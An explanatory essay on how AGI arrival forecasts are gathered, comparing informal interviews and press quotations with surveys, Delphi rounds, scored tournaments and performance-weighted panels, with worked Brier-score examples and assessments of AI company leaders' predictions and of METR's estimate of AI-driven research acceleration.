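# Informal expert interviews versus structured elicitation for forecasting general AI

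## Two ways of asking experts when general AI will arrive

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Governments, investors and people choosing a career want to know when it will arrive. Nobody can measure directly how far away it is, so they ask experts. One way is informal consultation through conversation, journalism or interviews, with no fixed question, no defined sample of experts and no rule for scoring the answers. The other is structured elicitation, in which organisers put fixed questions to chosen experts, ask for probabilities and combine the answers by a rule set in advance.

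The answers differ by decades. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In October, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, expected general AI within two to three years. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65% in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). On Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, the forecast in February 2026 gave general AI even odds of arriving by 2033. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026),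 a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 and a one-in-four chance of a date after 2065, assuming general AI arrives before 2100.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of experts in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and concluded that no group can settle the date and that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". Its reviewer gave some weight to all of them. That is sensible for one person, but a reader with different sympathies would weight the groups differently and arrive at a date in a different decade.

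### From overheard opinion to weighted panels

There is no sharp line between informal and structured methods. It helps to ask of each one who picked the experts, who worded the question, whether the answer was a probability, and whether anyone later scored it.

| Method | Who chooses the experts | Who words the question | Is the answer a probability? | Does anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
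| Overheard opinion | Chance | Whoever is talking | Rarely | No |
| Press quotation | Reporter, or the speaker's own company | Reporter or speaker | Rarely | No |
| Published interview | Interviewer | Interviewer, who may change it mid-conversation | Sometimes | Seldom, and only if a reader takes the trouble |
| Survey | Organisers, by a stated rule | Organisers, in the same words for everyone | Usually | Seldom |
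| Delphi rounds | Organisers | Organisers | Often, or else a date or range | Seldom |
| Scored tournament | Organisers, or the forecasters volunteer | Organisers, with a rule for settling the outcome | Yes | Yes, once outcomes are known |
| Performance-weighted panel | Organisers | Organisers | Yes, usually as a range with stated odds | Yes, before combining the answers |

Hassabis's estimate shows what is missing from entries near the top of the table. Kanchwala's article retells a *Wall Street Journal* profile that gives Hassabis's estimate from earlier in 2026 as three to five years. Other outlets cite longer windows from his appearances at Davos and at a summit in India, so Kanchwala calls the exact trajectory disputed. Hassabis also attached no probability to "two to three years", so it could mean that he was nearly certain or that he thought it slightly more likely than not.

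A long interview gives experts more room to explain their views. *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026) draws on extensive interviews that OpenAI's leaders gave to *Time*. In such interviews, the interviewer can ask for reasons and follow up on vague replies, which a questionnaire does badly. But the interviewer still decides whom to talk to, and the next interviewer will put the question differently, so nobody can combine the two answers.

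The research group AI Impacts sends the same questions to thousands of people who have recently published AI papers. Its 2023 survey gave a median arrival date of 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, surveys the same people every month and began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Its founders, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), wrote in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they started it because public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts".

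In a Delphi exercise, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each expert first gives an estimate in private. The organisers send round a summary of the group's estimates and arguments without names, the experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity keeps famous or forceful members from deciding the result. The group may still converge on a wrong answer, since people may also move towards the middle because it seems safe.

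Tournaments add scoring. Forecasters answer many questions with known closing dates, and the organisers compare each answer with what happened. Over time this identifies generalists with unusually good records, whom researchers call superforecasters. A performance-weighted panel goes further and gives experts with better scores more weight in the combined forecast. The scores come from seed questions, which the organisers mix with the real ones and whose answers they know or soon will. In the best-known version, by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the weights depend on each expert's calibration and informativeness on the seed questions.

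Most surveys about general AI are structured but don't weight respondents by accuracy. They give everyone the same weight or report the median, so a respondent with a poor forecasting record counts as much as one with an excellent record. Weighting by accuracy can change the result considerably. Suppose three experts put the chance of general AI by 2035 at 10%, 30% and 80%. With equal weights, the mean is 40% and the median is 30%. If the most cautious expert did best on the seed questions used to test accuracy and earned 70% of the weight, with 20% for the middle expert and 10% for the boldest, the weighted mean falls to 21%. Swapping the weights of the most cautious and boldest experts raises it to 63%.

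LEAP partly allows selection by track record, because it reports superforecasters separately from experts. But this selection applies to a whole group, and the track record is on subjects other than general AI. It made little difference in spring 2026, when the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

### Calibration, informativeness and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts.

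Calibration is also fairly easy to achieve. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. Evaluating forecasters therefore also requires a measure of informativeness, meaning how narrow their stated ranges are compared with a background range. LEAP's experts put the middle half of their probability between 2039 and 2065, which covers 26 of the 74 years between 2026 and 2100, or about a third of the range open to them. An expert who gave 2030 to 2034 for the same middle half would be far more informative but would run a much greater risk of being wrong.

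The usual score for yes-or-no questions is one that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. The example below uses two invented forecasters and five events.

| Event | Outcome | Anna's forecast | Squared gap | Ben's forecast | Squared gap |
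|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.24** | | **0.17** |

Anna is perfectly calibrated: she said 60% five times, and three of the five events happened. Yet she does barely better than someone who says 50% to everything and scores 0.25. Ben is overconfident, since only three of his four 90% forecasts came true, and his miss on the fifth event costs him more than all his other forecasts together. He still wins, because he mostly told the events that would happen from the ones that would not. (Five questions are far too few to show that Ben is the better forecaster. He may have been lucky.)

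Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p but states q, their expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. Exaggerating for attention or hedging for safety therefore makes the expected score worse, a penalty that someone talking to a reporter doesn't face.

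### Why nobody can score a forecast of general AI yet

A Brier score requires recording the outcome as 1 or 0, and people in the field disagree about which to record for 2026. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra that September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought no definition was stable enough to judge the claim against. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes press coverage of a briefing in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". A 60% forecast of general AI by the end of 2026 would score 0.16 if Huang is right and 0.36 if Walsh is right, and nobody has the authority to decide between them.

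Part of the trouble is that forecasters are aiming at different targets:

- OpenAI's charter speaks of "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Johnson objects that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.
- The AI Impacts surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey used the same name for a lower bar, machines that do most human professions as well as a typical person.
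- Lifland and colleagues forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.
- LEAP requires a system on sale to the public. In every mainly non-physical occupation it must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.
- Metaculus sets four conditions, including robotic skills.
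- Hassabis wants the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

Some of these describe a capability that might exist inside one laboratory, while LEAP's describes a product at a given price. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, separates when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when it affects society. The review points out that a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who sees no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because the review also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking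 at the same data, still reach very different dates.

Organisers have tried two ways of deciding whether general AI has arrived, and both have drawbacks. Metaculus writes conditions that an outsider can check. Sarma and colleagues think such conditions narrow the target and so probably lead to earlier forecast dates. 80,000 Hours finds the Metaculus conditions too strict about robotics, which lags behind, but also too loose, because a system could meet them without being able to carry out long projects. LEAP counts general AI as having arrived when more than half of its own members agree that it has. This settles the outcome, but members then have to forecast their colleagues' future opinions as well as the technology.

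Even with a perfect definition, the arrival of general AI would be a single event, and therefore weak evidence of who forecasts well. If the fifth event in the table above were the only one, Anna would beat Ben by 0.36 to 0.81, reversing the ranking from the full set.

Forecasters who name a near date are also proved right or wrong sooner than those who say 2050, who are safe for a generation. Müller and Bostrom (2016) remarked in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked. If the date keeps moving back as it approaches, the forecast can never be checked. Sarma and colleagues note that the historical data for this 25-year pattern are thin, but LEAP's median of 2050 was 24 years away when its members gave it.

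People can already score the steps that a forecaster expects on the way to general AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed a scenario they had helped to write and found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84% from the start, so the grade depended partly on how they averaged the results. They were also grading their own work.

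By November, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the gain. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the same scenario. Under even their most aggressive model from less than three months earlier, a speed-up of that size by November had a less than 4% chance. This looks like a bad miss, but its size is uncertain because METR also said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not surprise it.

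## Interviews, quoted experts and the public predictions of AI company leaders

Most people encounter forecasts of general AI in interviews or news stories long before they see a survey. The writer Martin Ford collected enough of these forecasts to examine as a group. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he interviewed 23 prominent people in AI and asked each for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of human-level AI.

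Ford called this a "very informal survey", but his question was better posed than most press questions because it fixed the probability and left only the year open. Five people declined to guess. Only two of the other 18 went on the record, as most did not want their names attached. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and director of engineering at Google, said 2029, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, said 2200. The mean of the 18 answers was 2099, according to Luckbox Magazine's *When Will Science Achieve AI*.

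That mean comes from only 18 answers, and a few of them can shift it by years. Without Brooks it falls to about 2093. If the five who declined had all agreed with Kurzweil, the mean of 23 answers would have been 2084, and if they had all agreed with Brooks, 2121. Luckbox Magazine reports that a number of the 18 expected general AI within 20 years, so some of the others must have named dates well past 2100 for the average to reach 2099. The mean falls between these early and late dates and may not match any individual's forecast.

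Around 2012, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reported that he regularly asked experienced AI researchers about past progress rather than for a date. He asked how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years, and whether progress was speeding up. A typical answer was 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years, so Hanson inferred that human-level AI was probably that far away.

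Hanson's question has an advantage over Ford's because it asks people about progress they have watched in a field they know. But Hanson asked only a small number of people he happened to meet, nobody knew how much progress was needed in total, and the inference assumes a constant pace. That assumption has held up poorly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) recounts that AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026, which is hard to reconcile with centuries of work still to do.

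### Ninety-five public predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked at predictions about AI that people had volunteered in public. They used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

The predictions took different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median expert's prediction when a source collected several experts' opinions. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgment because they could describe a range or an end date. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about partial or superintelligent AI.

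The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed, most of them made before the funding slump of the 1980s and 1990s, had a similar pattern. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those that had already failed.

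It also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The researchers could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the theory.

The experts' predictions cluster only modestly. A third of the experts chose the same ten-year window, which Armstrong and Sotala called weak evidence of a preference.

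The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, written for AI Impacts, Grace (2016) noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Its column for how each person had arrived at the prediction included the option "expert authority", which meant roughly an expert's intuition without further argument, or a layperson's reliance on experts. Exactly 62 predictions carried that label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had probably misread it. Kurzweil, Brooks and three others had therefore been counted as experts when they gave no reasons and as non-experts when they did.

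Armstrong then recounted the data by what each forecaster did for a living. AGI researchers here are people working specifically on general AI.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and a few more predictions could change any of these percentages. Still, people working on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to put it 10 to 25 years away, and their predictions were closer to those of futurists than to those of their own colleagues. Perhaps they knew more, or perhaps people who think general AI is near are the ones who choose to work on it. In the second case, asking "the people who know most about it" selects for optimism.

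The rest of the study is still useful. AI Impacts points out that when predictions are spread over a century, most of them must be inaccurate, although the distribution as a whole could still be informative. It also treats the similarity between old and new predictions as weak evidence that people were not responding much to events.

Another limitation of the database is that it seems to have counted a 1970s survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie as one prediction, although Michie had asked about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most of the computer scientists he surveyed did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right, whereas the few known public predictions from that time were too early. In this one comparison, the people who volunteered predictions were more optimistic than those surveyed.

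### How bias gets into a quoted forecast

Reporters and authors approach people they have heard of. Ford spoke to Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, Yoshua Bengio and others of similar standing, whom Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) described as among "the West's most illustrious" people in AI. Fame of this kind is a reward for research or for building companies, and it is no evidence of skill at forecasting. (Among the political experts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied, the ones whom the media quoted most tended to forecast worse.)

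Some of those approached then refuse, and not at random. Ford writes that many interviewees were reluctant to answer because the path to general AI was highly uncertain and had an unknown number of hurdles. If the five who declined felt this most strongly, the 18 answers left out the people with the widest uncertainty. Surveys have the same problem when people don't reply, but their organisers can at least count the people they invited and compare them with those who answered.

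The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Ford's question produced an average wait of 81 years and Hanson's a wait of centuries. Ford and Hanson both report what they asked, but newspapers usually quote an expert's answer without the question. An expert asked "When will we have AGI?" tends to give a date, while one asked "Could we have AGI by 2030?" may say yes and mean only that it is possible.

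Ford printed every date, but only the earliest and the latest had names beside them. This may not be a coincidence. Kurzweil had given the earliest date, 2029, many times before and risked nothing by repeating it. People whose dates fell in between, with no public position to defend, had more reason to stay anonymous.

Even fewer answers get repeated. Axios opened its story with the disagreement between Kurzweil, who said 11 years, and Brooks, who said 182. SIDO Lyon's *When AI Experts Predict AGI Achievement*, which reposts a news story from the same week, also gave these two answers before the average. Readers who remember any of the 18 answers in the book's survey will probably remember these two. Ford's own summary to Axios was much less memorable: "This is an unsettled field. It's not like physics."

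Small biases at each step multiply. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers expect general AI within ten years, and that they are twice as likely as the others to be on a reporter's list, twice as likely to agree to talk, and twice as likely to say something the editor keeps. Each of them is then eight times as likely to appear in print. The newspaper will print 160 quotations from the minority for every 80 from the majority, so two-thirds of the experts it quotes will expect general AI within ten years, compared with one-fifth of the field, even if nobody lies or exaggerates. These numbers are invented, and the bias could run the other way at an outlet that prefers sceptics.

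### Scoring what company leaders said

The heads of AI companies have a reason to name early dates, because early dates appeal to investors and recruits. They also see their companies' unreleased systems. Checking their predictions that came with deadlines is the way to find out whether the incentive or the inside knowledge matters more. The statements below are some of the best-known ones by Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

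| Who and when | What they predicted | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024 | "increasingly likely" that AI will "superset the intelligence of any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, December 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined, at about "100%" | 2030 | Open |
| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Missed, on the usual reading |
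| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | End of 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for software in general |
| Altman, mid-2025 | Release of the model GPT-5 in the summer | September 2025 | Happened |

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported Musk's prediction and the one Amodei made in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Only Musk's "100%" is a probability, and it is reckless because a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets the worst possible Brier score. "Increasingly likely" could mean almost anything above zero. Altman's "may" makes his prediction about agents almost impossible to prove wrong, although most readers took it as a forecast, and Altman also said that the agents would materially change what companies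 produce.

Two websites have graded such statements, both harshly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September. It marked the predictions about code, agents and superhuman intelligence as missed, as well as Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists. The only one it marked correct was AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Intelligibberish's anonymous scorecard, *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), found "0 clean wins" among five predictions.

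These grades depend on the criteria the graders chose. Hinton had said it was obvious that within five years "deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger tested whether AI had displaced radiologists and found that their number in the United States had grown by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth is good evidence against Hinton's advice, but much weaker evidence about whether the software reads scans better, which is what he predicted. Intelligibberish did not give Altman full credit for his GPT-5 prediction because it judged the model disappointing, though the model arrived in the season he had named.

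Which predictions a record includes matters as much as how they are marked. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI", which are usually bold. Cautious predictions also fail, but with less publicity. For example, the collection *2025 in AI predictions* includes Jessica Taylor's 2023 prediction that AI would probably still fail in 2025 at some word puzzle that is easy for humans, such as producing a 20-word sequence with certain repetitions. Taylor later marked it false and wrote, "I underestimated LLM progress". A fair record of informal forecasting would need to include both kinds of error, and nobody has compiled a complete one.

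The most instructive miss is Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code by September. He did not say whose code. AI was plainly not writing 90% of the world's code by then, though nobody measures that share well. The prediction was much closer to the truth inside Anthropic. According to the company, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its model Claude now wrote much of it. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, and "much of it" does not mean 90%. Still, someone who dismissed the prediction as salesmanship in March 2025 would have been further from the truth about AI laboratories than someone who believed it and added a year.

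Anthropic has also said that it expects "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction easier to check by interpreting "powerful AI" as AI that would fully or almost fully automate AI research and most scientific research that people can do remotely. Redwood Research thought this unlikely by early 2027, but gave Anthropic credit for making a prediction. That credit seems right, since nobody can check a company's timeline if it never gives a date.

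### Do six months take six to 18?

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, rates company leaders' forecasts much more favourably than the two scorecards do. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Company leaders were mostly the exception, as they were slightly too optimistic. In Todd's view, someone who assumed that whatever they predicted within six months would happen in six to 18 months would have "done pretty well".

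Whether that holds depends on which statements are included. Todd's rule amounts to multiplying the leaders' waiting times by a factor between one and three, so it is easy to apply to the statements in the table.

- **Code.** Six months from March 2025 becomes September 2025 to September 2026. The prediction fits if it was about code at AI companies. It fails if it was about all software.
- **Agents.** A year from January 2025 becomes January 2026 to January 2028. Agents had changed the output of at least one company by mid-2026, namely Anthropic, which makes them.
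- **AI smarter than any single human.** A year from December 2024 becomes December 2025 to December 2027. People disagree about whether this has happened, and the window stays open for another year.

None of the leaders' misses clearly breaks the rule, but it would have been hard for any of them to do so. Because the rule triples deadlines, a one-year forecast made in late 2024 can't be called wrong until late 2027. The rule has been properly tested only on forecasts of a few months, which tend to be about products and coding.

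Repeated predictions make the selection problem worse. Musk has predicted general AI "within the next year" for several years running, according to Intelligibberish. If general AI arrives in 2027, his latest forecasts will be right and the older ones wrong. A reviewer could honestly report either result, depending on which year's forecast they included.

The period also matters, because leaders who always promise rapid progress will look good over 18 months of rapid progress, just as a permanently bullish investor looks good in a rising market. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that it did. Todd also had a stake in the result. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. To his credit, he scored his own forecasts too, and found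 that his clearest misses underestimated the pace of progress.

The finding probably holds for technical steps a few months away. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from more work and money, from insight. People forecast grind fairly well. A company head who predicts next year's coding model is mostly forecasting grind, and knows the company's plans and budget. General AI may need insights that nobody has had, in which case that private knowledge helps much less. Todd's rule, applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, would put general AI between 2028 and 2035, but there is no evidence that a correction learned on six-month forecasts works on three-year ones.

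A single forecast, right or wrong, is poor evidence of a forecaster's skill. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but a reader would need to see both men's other forecasts to judge how well either of them predicts AI progress.

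### What insiders can tell an interviewer

The best argument for informal consultation is that an interviewer can ask experts for their reasons, which are often more useful than the dates they give. Armstrong and Sotala argue that experts who disagree tend to talk past each other until someone draws out their hidden assumptions, after which the disagreement may come down to a narrower question that evidence can settle. A reader cannot tell from a median of 2050 on a questionnaire whether the respondents doubt the algorithms, the supply of chips or the willingness of companies to spend.

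Insiders also know things that outsiders don't. The strongest example is METR's study inside Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models and that METR also reviewed employee surveys. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

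The main public evidence for METR's estimate is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports that the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

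In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. The public cannot check the 80% figure. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers, and adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project or see the full version, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for crediting AI were among the redactions.

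Most people saw a simpler version of the news. The summary accompanying AP's story (AP, 2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". It left out other analyses of the same data, whose estimates ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the old pace.

The episode also allows a rare comparison between a company's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public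 sentence wasn't false, but it gave a firm answer where the company had privately been unsure, and it erred toward understatement, whereas AI companies are usually accused of exaggerating.

Anthropic treats a doubling of its pace that is plausibly due to AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

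In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that outsiders should have believed insiders without the private evidence, because insiders had been "shouting from the rooftops" that progress was speeding up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the documentation for its model Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In this case, listening to the company would have worked better than relying on Greenblatt's forecast.

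### Why asking staff how much faster they work is not enough

Insiders' claims are hard to rely on because their answers depend heavily on the question. In November 2025 Anthropic published estimates from heavy users among its staff of how much its model Claude Opus 4.5 sped up their work. The median was twofold and the mean more than threefold, according to posts that the forum user wunan collected. One commenter suspected that the numbers were inflated and noted that, if accurate, they would put progress ahead of even the most aggressive scenarios.

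METR had doubts about such answers too. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The same respondents estimated that the tools had increased the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. METR found tentative reasons to think that even these figures were too high. That month METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and considered a survey of the company's staff weak evidence, because of its small sample and its framing, and because nobody had checked whether the respondents' answers were calibrated.

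Cotra shows how individuals can speed up a lot while the company speeds up much less. AI improves because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

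Researchers' labour is in turn only one ingredient of better algorithms, since ideas need testing and tests need computing power. In the simple model that Cotra uses, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If experiments are held fixed, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the labour estimate to roughly ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting by late 2026.

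The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate overall progress from a reported speed-up. If the staff who reported a twofold speed-up in 2025 were right, algorithms would have improved about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). With half of progress still coming from computing power, the company's overall progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast. So the commenter who doubted the number and the staff who reported it may not have disagreed much. An interviewer who asked "how much faster are you?" and reported the answer as the speed of AI progress would have misled readers badly, even though the source was honest and the quotation accurate.

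Cotra's agreement with the staff estimate is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and the equal split between labour and experiments is an assumption. METR's estimate was more credible than a collection of quotations because METR's staff could check what employees told them against internal records, which journalists seldom get to see.

### How one estimate moved a forecast

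The AI Futures Project, which includes Lifland and colleagues, revised its forecasts five days after METR published its report. The group focuses on what it calls a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. In November, every author thought it would likely arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

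They estimated their dates in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027. Extending staff reports of their speed-up gave mid-2028, though the authors warn that self-reports may overstate the speed-up. Their main forecasting model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched their reading of METR's estimate, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November. The date moved later when they also required the histories to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

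Several methods agree on roughly the same year, but this is weaker support than it seems because much of the evidence comes from one company. Anthropic supplied the automation chart, its staff supplied the self-reports, and METR's estimate relies on data from inside the company. If benchmark scores have exaggerated Anthropic's recent progress, the straight-line extrapolation and the filtered model will both give dates that are too early. METR got 1.4 when it included all developers' models, which allows for a smaller contribution from AI than the 1.7 used in the model.

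Lifland and colleagues also say that they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made modelling errors, although they doubt that these would change the main conclusions. Their post argues for pausing or slowing frontier AI development, so they are advocates as well as forecasters. Even so, they wrote down probabilities, published their earlier forecasts alongside the new ones and admitted that events had differed greatly from their model's predictions. Readers can therefore check their work in a way that they cannot check a company leader's "two to three years".

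Their revision was reasonable if METR read the redacted evidence correctly. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, and until Anthropic releases more of the evidence, they are relying on the judgment of a few people who spent eleven weeks there.

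## Surveys of AI researchers: how wording and averaging change the date

In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. They chose from a short list of waiting times, and very few picked less than 20 years. The rest split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Michie didn't ask for probabilities, so people who were sure of 50 years gave the same answer as people who were guessing.

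Forty years later, in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom did ask four groups for probabilities, in the form of the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They used the lower bar of doing most human professions as well as a typical person. Across all four groups, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on general AI, 29% among the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and 10% among members of the Greek AI association. The conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Their median was 2040, while the most-cited researchers' was 2050.

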